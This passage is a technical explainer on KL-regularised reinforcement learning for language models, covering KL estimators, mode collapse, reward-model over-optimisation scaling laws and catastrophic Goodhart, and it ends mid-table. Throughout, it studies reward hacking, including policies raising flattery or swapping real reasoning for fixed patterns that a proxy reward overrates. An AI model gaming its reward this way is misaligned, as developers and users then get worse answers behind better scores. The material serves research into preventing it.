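Exact KL divergence requires a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from samples. Write u for the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), of an output that the current policy has just sampled. The three usual estimates are

k1 = u

k2 = u²/2

k3 = exp(−u) − 1 + u

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. In k3, exp(−u) is the ratio π_ref/π, which averages to 1 over the policy's samples, so the extra terms cancel on average and k3 is also unbiased. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1. k2 is close to k3 for small log-ratios, but the average of k2 is not the KL divergence.

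The table applies all three to the tilted policy for β = 1, treating each response as a single choice.

| Response | Base probability | Policy probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.14 | −1.28 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

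Here k1 needs about seven times as many samples as k3 for the same precision. But k3 can be extremely noisy when the policy has nearly eliminated an output. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001 and the policy samples it, k1 is −6.2 and k3 is 493. A spike in logged k3 may therefore come from just a few tokens.

### In the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of drift can still produce the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A Comedy of Estimators* by splitting the gradient of average drift into two parts. One part comes from how the estimate for each response changes with the policy, and the other from how the chance of sampling that response changes. A penalty in the loss captures only the first part, because the software differentiates the estimate but not the sampling. A penalty in the reward captures only the second, because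 the software treats the reward as a fixed number.

For k1, the first part averages to zero, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. Putting k1 in the loss instead gives no restraint on average, a mistake Tang and Munos found in open-source code. For k3, neither part is correct alone, but using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct total.

The next table shows how each version changes the logits of A, B and C in the example above. A correct penalty should raise the logits of A and B, which are now rarer than under the base policy, and lower that of C. The last column gives the outcome when Shah and colleagues trained language models on fresh samples.

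| Penalty | A | B | C | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | +0.28 | +0.30 | −0.57 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| k2 in the loss (correct) | +0.28 | +0.30 | −0.57 | not tested |
| k3 in the loss | +0.36 | +0.10 | −0.46 | stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.09 | +0.20 | −0.11 | collapsed |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty makes A even rarer, because k3 is positive whether a response has become more or less common. A's penalty of 1.32 is above the average of 0.70, so training moves away from A. On average this version minimises KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π). The subtracted term grows without limit as a response disappears, which may explain the collapses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports a related problem when it uses later drift to assign credit to tokens. There, k3 can only count against a token, and k1 worked better.

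GRPO puts k3 in the loss. The average gradient of k3 is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π) at each token, on text that the trained policy wrote. This pulls the policy back towards the reference, but it doesn't optimise the objective J. The k2 loss is the drift term in APA's squared error, so its gradient, like APA's, is correct for a single choice but leaves out later drift.

With GRPO, putting the penalty in the reward also keeps β consistent across prompts, because GRPO divides the penalty and the score by the same standard deviation. But a penalty in the reward stays fixed until the next batch, while one in the loss changes with every gradient step.

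### Testing the combinations

Shah and colleagues used RLOO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with a program checking the answers. They tried values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed at least partly. With k1 in the loss, some Qwen runs and most Llama runs became unstable, probably because the term adds noise even though it averages to zero.

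Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its scores with Qwen were 6% higher in relative terms on maths and 19% higher on college science questions, which were not part of the training. With Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. In a shorter test on Qwen, all three versions with a correct gradient (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places) beat k3 in the loss.

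These comparisons use the same β but don't match the amount of drift. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy with both stable versions, so k1 may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less. Policies trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the base when the researchers measured KL(π_ref ‖ π), but they don't think this explains the gap in scores.

None of the four versions tested gives an exact gradient on old samples. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the weights that would correct this. Shah and colleagues note that multiplying each token's estimate by π/π_old in the loss is enough for per-token drift. Whole-response drift would need whole-response weights, which are impractical for long responses.

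An inexact penalty can still be useful. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles, using samples from older checkpoints, runs without a penalty became unstable. Adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss kept training stable, with a β of only 0.005.

The evidence favours putting k1 in the reward by default. In verl this means setting `use_kl_in_reward` to true and `kl_penalty` to "kl". In OpenRLHF it means choosing the "k1" estimator and leaving `use_kl_loss` off. The developer can still log k3 as a less noisy measure of drift.

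### What a KL penalty doesn't guarantee

A penalty discourages drift but doesn't cap it. At β = 0.1, if the reward model overrates a response by 5 points, the extra reward can offset the penalty for 50 nats of drift.

A hard limit on KL divergence doesn't rule out bad behaviour either, because KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, not whether the change is for the better. If the base policy flatters the user in 1% of its responses, raising that to 50% can take as little as 1.6 nats per response. Even a behaviour that started at one in a million responses could reach 50% with 6.2 nats.

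Averaging can also hide rare failures. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates this using bell curves, with a policy that puts 5% of its probability on a new cluster six standard deviations from the base policy's average. If the rest of the policy has barely moved, the cluster raises KL(π ‖ π_ref) from 0.04 to 0.75 nats, which is easy to notice. If the rest has shifted by two standard deviations, KL(π ‖ π_ref) rises from 2.00 to 2.62. In that second case, the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), rises only from 2.00 to 2.05. Late in a run, a developer is more likely to find a new failure by reading the responses with the largest log-ratios than by watching the average.

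*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) claims stronger protection, arguing that a model can't gain overall by replacing real reasoning with a fixed pattern, because the KL penalty grows with response length. The proof assumes that the model deviates by at least a minimum amount at a constant fraction of tokens. Even then, the conclusion depends on β. A deviation of 0.1 nats at each of 1,000 tokens adds up to 100 nats, but at β = 0.001 that reduces the reward by only 0.1 points.

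### When the target itself lacks variety

Mode collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when a policy could give many good responses but settles on one or a few. Developers often expect a KL penalty to prevent it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the tilted policy is often collapsed already, so a perfect optimiser would still lose variety. Their argument uses the ratio of two tilted probabilities:

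π_tilt(y₁) / π_tilt(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-scoring one becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model's scores easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to quality.

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their probability ratio is the same as under the reference policy. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a correct but unusual answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. When the rarer response has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at one value of β. For B and C in the running example, that value is 2/log 4, or about 1.44, and C is more likely than B only when β is below it.

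Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) take the opposite view in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train a model to write faulty reasoning and a reward model to detect it, with a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness on both. They argue that the penalty rules out mode collapse if the reference policy gives every output some probability. This is correct if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. But at β = 0.1, the running example's target gives B a probability of only 8 × 10⁻⁹, so a user would almost never see it.

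Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of variety to the optimiser, which minimises KL(π ‖ π_tilt) instead of KL(π_tilt ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when the network can't represent the target, and that it matters less for language models because they are flexible.

Changing the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) isn't a reliable fix, because it also changes the target. The optimum becomes β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example at β = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.16, 0.19 and 0.66, so C dominates more than under the usual penalty. At β = 0.1 the new target keeps more variety than the usual one, but C still gets 96%. In tests by He and colleagues, measuring drift from the sampler in this reversed direction made learning steadier but led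 to lower final rewards.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) describe a feedback loop in training in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. Gradient ascent on expected reward changes a response's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so if two responses are equally good, the more common one gains faster. A KL penalty opposes this loop, and exact optimisation would stop at the tilted policy, but the penalty pulls back only weakly when β is small.

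One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggests that both explanations matter. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2". Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model favoured. The target should have kept the base model's ratio between the two, so it can't fully explain why the other answer disappeared. Sinha and colleagues' feedback loop, or sampling noise under a weak penalty, could have eliminated it.

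The two groups also propose different remedies. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, changes the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold so that those responses become equally likely under the target. With a threshold of 1 and β = 1 in the running example, C's reward falls from 3 to 2.39, and B and C each get a probability of 0.41. In a test on creative questions with a learned reward, MARA scored 15.4 on the training reward model, slightly below RLOO's 15.6. On a different reward model it scored 1.45, or 1.60 with the reversed penalty, compared with 1.28 for RLOO. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the gain with the reversed penalty is more convincing.

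Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the response's share of its group, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. This doesn't suit a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores have no natural zero. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 would give probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Adding 5 to each reward leaves the preferences unchanged but changes the probabilities to 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42.

Action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), a variant of the advantage from 2023, is meant to make updates stop after a finite change, without any penalty. It compares a token's outcome with a prediction for that token instead of the average for all tokens at that point. Once the prediction is correct, the difference is zero and the updates stop.

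In the simplest case, each response's logit rises by exactly its reward, so two options that start equally likely and have rewards of 10 and 11 end up at 27% and 73%. The running example ends at the tilted policy for β = 1. Results with neural networks are less encouraging. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tiny transformer trained with ACTDE kept a mixed strategy, but the strategy varied between trials and sometimes seemed to drift towards random choice. There are no successful tests on pretrained language models.

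### Training without a penalty

Besides GLM-5 and Kimi K3, other recent models have also been trained without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier examples with rule-based rewards. They are *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a 355-billion-parameter open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and the report on Olmo, a family of open models. *OLMo 3 Think*, a set of study notes on the Olmo report, gives more flexible updates as the reason for omitting the penalty, and lists a mixture of training domains as the protection against over-optimisation.

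Developers may also drop the penalty to save memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and maths questions, dropped it because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit on two H100 GPUs. Developers who train LoRA adapters don't have this problem because they can recover the base policy by switching the adapters off.

When a program checks the answers, omitting the penalty often helps. Shah and colleagues got their best results without one on a code-reasoning task with fresh samples. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version uses β = 0. The instability grew when tasks ran beyond 10 turns and was absent in tasks under 5. Lambert attributes it to drift from the sampler, which recipes like these now tend to control by masking tokens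 whose probabilities differ too much between the sampler and the policy being trained.

Drift from the base policy is still worth measuring in such runs. *RL's Razor* (2026), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that this drift predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model lost, with an R² of 0.96 according to Lambert's summary. Occasional measurements on saved checkpoints are enough, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory.

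The case for omitting the penalty is much weaker with a learned reward because, unlike a program's checks, a reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy drifts. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking with both reward models and AI judges. If a run mixes program-checked answers with learned rewards, the developer can set β to zero for the checked prompts and keep the penalty for the rest.

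## How far a learned reward can be optimised before quality falls

When a policy trains on a learned reward, its responses usually improve as it starts to drift, but further drift often makes them worse. To see why, suppose the true rewards of A, B and C in the running example are 0, 1 and 0.5. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so it correctly ranks A last but wrongly ranks C above B.

| β | Drift (nats) | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
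|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.58 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 2.83 | 0.53 | 15% |

At first, C gains probability mainly from A, a worse answer, so the true reward rises. Once A is rare, C can gain probability only from B, a better answer. The true reward peaks at a drift of about 0.65 nats (β ≈ 1.04), then falls towards 0.5, its value when the model always answers C. The proxy reward rises throughout.

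The last column shows how often the reward model picks the better of two different responses drawn from the policy. Its scores never change, but its accuracy drops from 86% to 15% because the policy increasingly produces B and C, the one pair the reward model gets wrong. That pair's share rises from 14% under the base policy to 59% at β = 1. Because the share starts so low, training a reward model on the base policy's pairs penalises the mistake only slightly.

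Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse over-optimisation as this kind of distribution shift. They show that even unlimited comparisons of the base policy's responses may not produce the best reward model for a later policy. They assume that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so it must be less accurate on some responses to be more accurate on others.

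### Whether quality has to fall

The eventual fall is not guaranteed, although Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call it "a structural guarantee" in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. If C's true reward were 1.5, the policy's true reward would rise each time β was lowered, even though the reward model would still overrate C by 1.5 points.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) consider policies that pick the best of n samples or tilt towards the proxy reward. According to their theorem, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, so it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

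The theorem is meant to cover any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some. Add a response D to the running example, with a base probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 1. The mean true reward still peaks at 0.58 and falls to 0.52 at β = 0.4, but then climbs to 0.99 at β = 0.2, as D becomes the most likely response. The conclusion holds if true reward, averaged over responses with the same proxy reward, rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy reward increases. This may often be roughly true, but a developer can't assume it.

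### The gold-model experiment

Tracing these curves with human judges would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

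One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results on single prompts are therefore noisy, and the gold model also makes mistakes.

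Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gain in gold reward is then approximately

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) For best-of-n, the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n if no two responses tie. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

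### Finding the peak

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the position and height of its peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Drift at the peak | a² / (4b²) | exp(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold gain at the peak | a² / (4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Drift at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak | 7.4 times the peak |

For reinforcement learning, the location of the peak is very sensitive to b. If a is 1, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats when b is 0.5 and at 20 nats when b is 0.4. A developer who fits the curve to the first few checkpoints could therefore badly mispredict where quality will peak.

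The curve is fairly flat near its peak. The next table gives the percentage of the peak gain at other amounts of drift. These percentages don't depend on a or b.

| Drift relative to the peak | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal drift lowers quality less than going to twice the ideal, so it makes sense to aim for less drift when it is unclear where quality peaks. The reinforcement learning formula is unreliable at very low drift because its slope approaches infinity as drift approaches zero.

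### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, while *a* hardly changed under reinforcement learning, so quality peaked later and at a higher level. Training on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, but one pass over four times as many did much better.

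Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same drift.

PPO drifted much further than best-of-n before reaching the same gold reward, and also before over-optimising. PPO can change the policy in ways that add drift without affecting the reward. A drift limit that works for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide for PPO, and probably for other training methods too. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

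Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A higher penalty made the policy stop drifting sooner. It also increased the proxy reward at a given drift, as the theory of the tilted policy suggests, but the gold reward at that drift stayed the same. A developer could therefore have got the same quality by training without the penalty and stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO runs.

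Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise in the scores can't by itself explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward still brings half a point of true reward on average.

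The experiment does not account for any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want, and Gao and colleagues note that correlations between reward models could make the setting unrealistic. But measurements made by a program can also show quality falling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems rises and then falls as n grows.

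### DPO can peak within the first pass

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against those in the dataset.

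For all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose and then fell as drift increased. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once. Models trained with IPO drifted less than those trained with the other two losses at the same β, and the largest showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC gave similar curves when the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless data.

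Most runs with a low β performed best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. That is about 180 steps at a batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. A developer who saves only the final checkpoint, or one per epoch, could miss the best model.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so these data give no reason to prefer either formula. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be noise.

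A common worry with DPO is that it makes chosen responses less likely. This effect followed the same pattern. The win rate improved while the probability of these responses fell somewhat, and got worse only when it fell further. Response length also explained more of the variation in smaller models' log-ratios, which fits the idea that a weaker model learns the simplest feature that distinguishes good responses from bad.

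### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Online DPO collects new pairs during training, but a flawed judge can still misdirect training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies to write stories, using language models as judges. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge then rated the policies on an Elo scale.

One of the 4-billion-parameter judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Training raised its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of pairs from 60% to 83%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 803 Elo but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the untrained judge had 542.

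Judges that gave only a verdict were less accurate than reasoning judges on the fixed pairs at every size, but they produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. They were also trained with supervised learning instead of GRPO, so the difference may not be due to reasoning. The gold judge agreed with the preferences implied by Reddit votes only 79% of the time, so its scores are uncertain too. A smaller test with another learned judge was inconclusive. Even so, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a weak basis for deciding how far to optimise.

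### How much drift the comparisons can support

A developer usually knows how many comparisons went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much drift that number can support. For M comparisons and a drift budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

A larger budget can bring more improvement up to K = log M, beyond which the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide the extra movement.

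Their model has a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The base policy chooses without knowing the rewards, while the trained policy can use the comparisons. They prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The bound combines two separate limits.

**The limit from drift.** No policy's reward minus priced drift can exceed β log Z, as the derivation of the tilted policy showed. Apply this to the true reward, measured from its average. For a normal distribution β log Z is σ²/(2β), so a policy with a drift of at most K satisfies

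gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, and the right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). This minimum is proportional to √K, which also helps explain why Gao and colleagues' curves are simplest as functions of the square root of KL.

**The limit from data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The highest of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

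They also show that a policy can come close to the bound. If the developer compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, noiseless labels reveal the full ranking, and the policy can choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. For large budgets, the gain is then about σ√(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Because log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when M is large. Noisy labels give the same result in the limit.

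### The implied budget for 300,000 comparisons

With M = 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, so the simple rule gives a budget of 12.6 nats per response. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.69 nats and raises the maximum gain by less than 3%. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about 40%.

The figure of 12.6 is near the top of a wide range. If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), the upper bound stops growing at 13.3 nats and the guaranteed gain at 6.7. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt (p = 0.01), they stop growing at 8.7 and 2.0 nats. Nobody knows the right value of p for a real dataset.

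Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples, or that tilting could reach by reweighting the same samples. They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M). These are the R² values for four of their ten settings:

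| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly show that returns from more data diminish quickly. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M fits almost as well and sometimes slightly better. The number of prompts also grew with M, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from covering more prompts, and 300,000 comparisons spread over 300,000 prompts could give different results.

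The experiment doesn't test the 12.6-nat budget, because the best of 8,192 samples is only 8.0 nats from the base policy, and reweighting those samples can't exceed 9.0 nats. If the simple rule held exactly, the gain under an 8-nat limit would level off at about 3,000 comparisons, but it kept growing up to 300,000. A small p could explain this, as could a true limit closer to log √M. In either case, the right budget would be well below 12.6 nats.

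The theory also doesn't show that quality falls beyond the budget. In the proofs, the proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, so its scores stay close to average for responses about which the comparisons provide little information. Optimising that proxy further stops improving quality but never lowers it. Real reward models, however, can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues found that the reward model's size also matters.

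Aouad and colleagues tested only selection and reweighting, and left policy training to future work. Since PPO needs much more drift than best-of-n for the same improvement, a PPO run at 12.6 nats could be well short of peak quality or, with a small reward model, well past it. The law is more useful for deciding whether to collect more comparisons than for setting a drift limit.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

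The normal distribution in this model makes extremely high rewards very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

Suppose the base policy produces a score above some high threshold t with probability P(t), and the trained policy raises this to c/t. The average score then rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the responses now score more than t. The cost in drift is approximately

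(c/t) × log( c / (t × P(t)) )

With heavy tails, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The table uses P(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, and the average score rises by about 15 points in every row.

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
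| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 |

The last policy is almost identical to the base policy. If the true reward has light tails, so little drift can barely change its average, and the 15-point gain is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. No choice of β prevents it, because the normaliser is infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum. With normally distributed errors, the drift required grows with t.

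The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. PPO learns only from responses it samples, and it would almost never sample one with a base probability of one in a billion. A language model with a length limit can produce only a finite number of responses, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though they can still behave as if they were over the range that matters.

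Optimisation stays useful if the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. The tilting factor exp(r/β) then splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Lowering β therefore raises the average true reward just as it would with a perfect reward model, although some of the policy's drift comes from favouring responses whose reward is overestimated.

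Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, including the one used to train Starling-7B-alpha with APA. The Starling reward model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The highest-scoring token sequence they found in a separate search scored only 1.9 points above the Llama model's average. It was also so improbable that training the model to produce it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only 0.02 points. A stronger search might find a sequence that is easier to exploit, and it was harder to tell whether scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

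Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the errors depend on true quality. In the running example, the errors are bounded, so they have no heavy tail, but they do depend on quality, because the only large one is for C, a response of middling quality.

Errors can do this kind of damage even if they average to zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except for responses whose true quality is within 1 point of average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score more than 1 point above average then have a mean true quality of 0.74, but those that score more than 4 points above average have a mean of only 0.32, because nearly all of them are ordinary responses that the reward model overrates. Raising the threshold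 further increases the mean again, but only slowly and never past 1. A developer can check for heavy tails by plotting the scores of several thousand responses from the base policy. To find errors that depend on quality, the developer needs a separate measure of quality for the responses that the reward model scores highest.

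## Ways to delay or prevent over-optimisation

Over-optimisation begins when the policy learns to favour responses that the reward model overrates. A developer can correct the scores, penalise drift towards rare responses more heavily, or change the update so that it avoids regions where the scores are unreliable. Each approach has delayed the fall in quality in some experiments, but most of these used policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer and relied on AI judges.

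### Retraining the reward model

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. In the previous section's example, the reward model gets only one pair wrong, B and C. That pair becomes much more common as the policy drifts, so new comparisons would contain far more examples of the mistake. The main drawback is that every update requires a new round of labelling.

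When a reward model is retrained, the labels need to bring new information. Reward Learning on Policy retrains the reward model on the policy's current responses but can generate the labels automatically. When Ackermann and colleagues tested their own implementation of it in 2025, it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. Wang and colleagues also warn in a survey that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots, so it makes sense to keep a separate judge, or some human comparisons, out of the retraining.

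### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues' own method needs no new labels. It retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each pair of responses the weight

(π(y₁) / π_base(y₁)) × (π(y₂) / π_base(y₂))

Pairs that the current policy is likely to write then get more weight. In the running example at β = 1, the pair B and C has a weight of 4.2 and the pair A and B has a weight of 0.21, so a mistake on B and C adds 20 times as much to the loss as the same mistake on A and B.

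For long responses, these weights vary too much to use directly, so the method raises the ratio to the power 0.001. A ratio of e⁻¹⁰⁰ then becomes 0.90, which makes the reweighting very mild. Every 100,000 training samples, the method retrains the reward model, makes the current policy the new KL reference, and resets the critic and the optimiser.

When a gold reward model judged Reddit summaries, the full method raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%, and Qwen2.5 1.5B's from 80.5% to 89.6%. Win rates on short chat replies rose by about 3 percentage points. The next table separates the effects of the method's parts, using one seed of Pythia 1B on summaries.

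| Change to PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59.6% |
| Reset the critic and optimiser | 60.0% |
| Move the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Most of the gain comes from moving the reference. The retrained reward model adds between 1 and 4 points, and some of that may come from retraining rather than the weights, because a second network makes somewhat different mistakes. The evidence that the weights help is therefore weak. The method also requires the developer to know how likely each old response was under the policy that generated it.

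### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Averaging their scores cancels errors that the models make independently. A more pessimistic version also subtracts their disagreement, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar responses. Neither version corrects a mistake that all the models share, and both multiply the compute needed for training and running reward models.

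In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compared such methods by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct without a KL penalty. The training reward model agreed with a larger, held-out one on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gain in held-out reward, averaged over five seeds, along with the gain in training reward and the drift at that point.

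| Method | Held-out gain | Training gain | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
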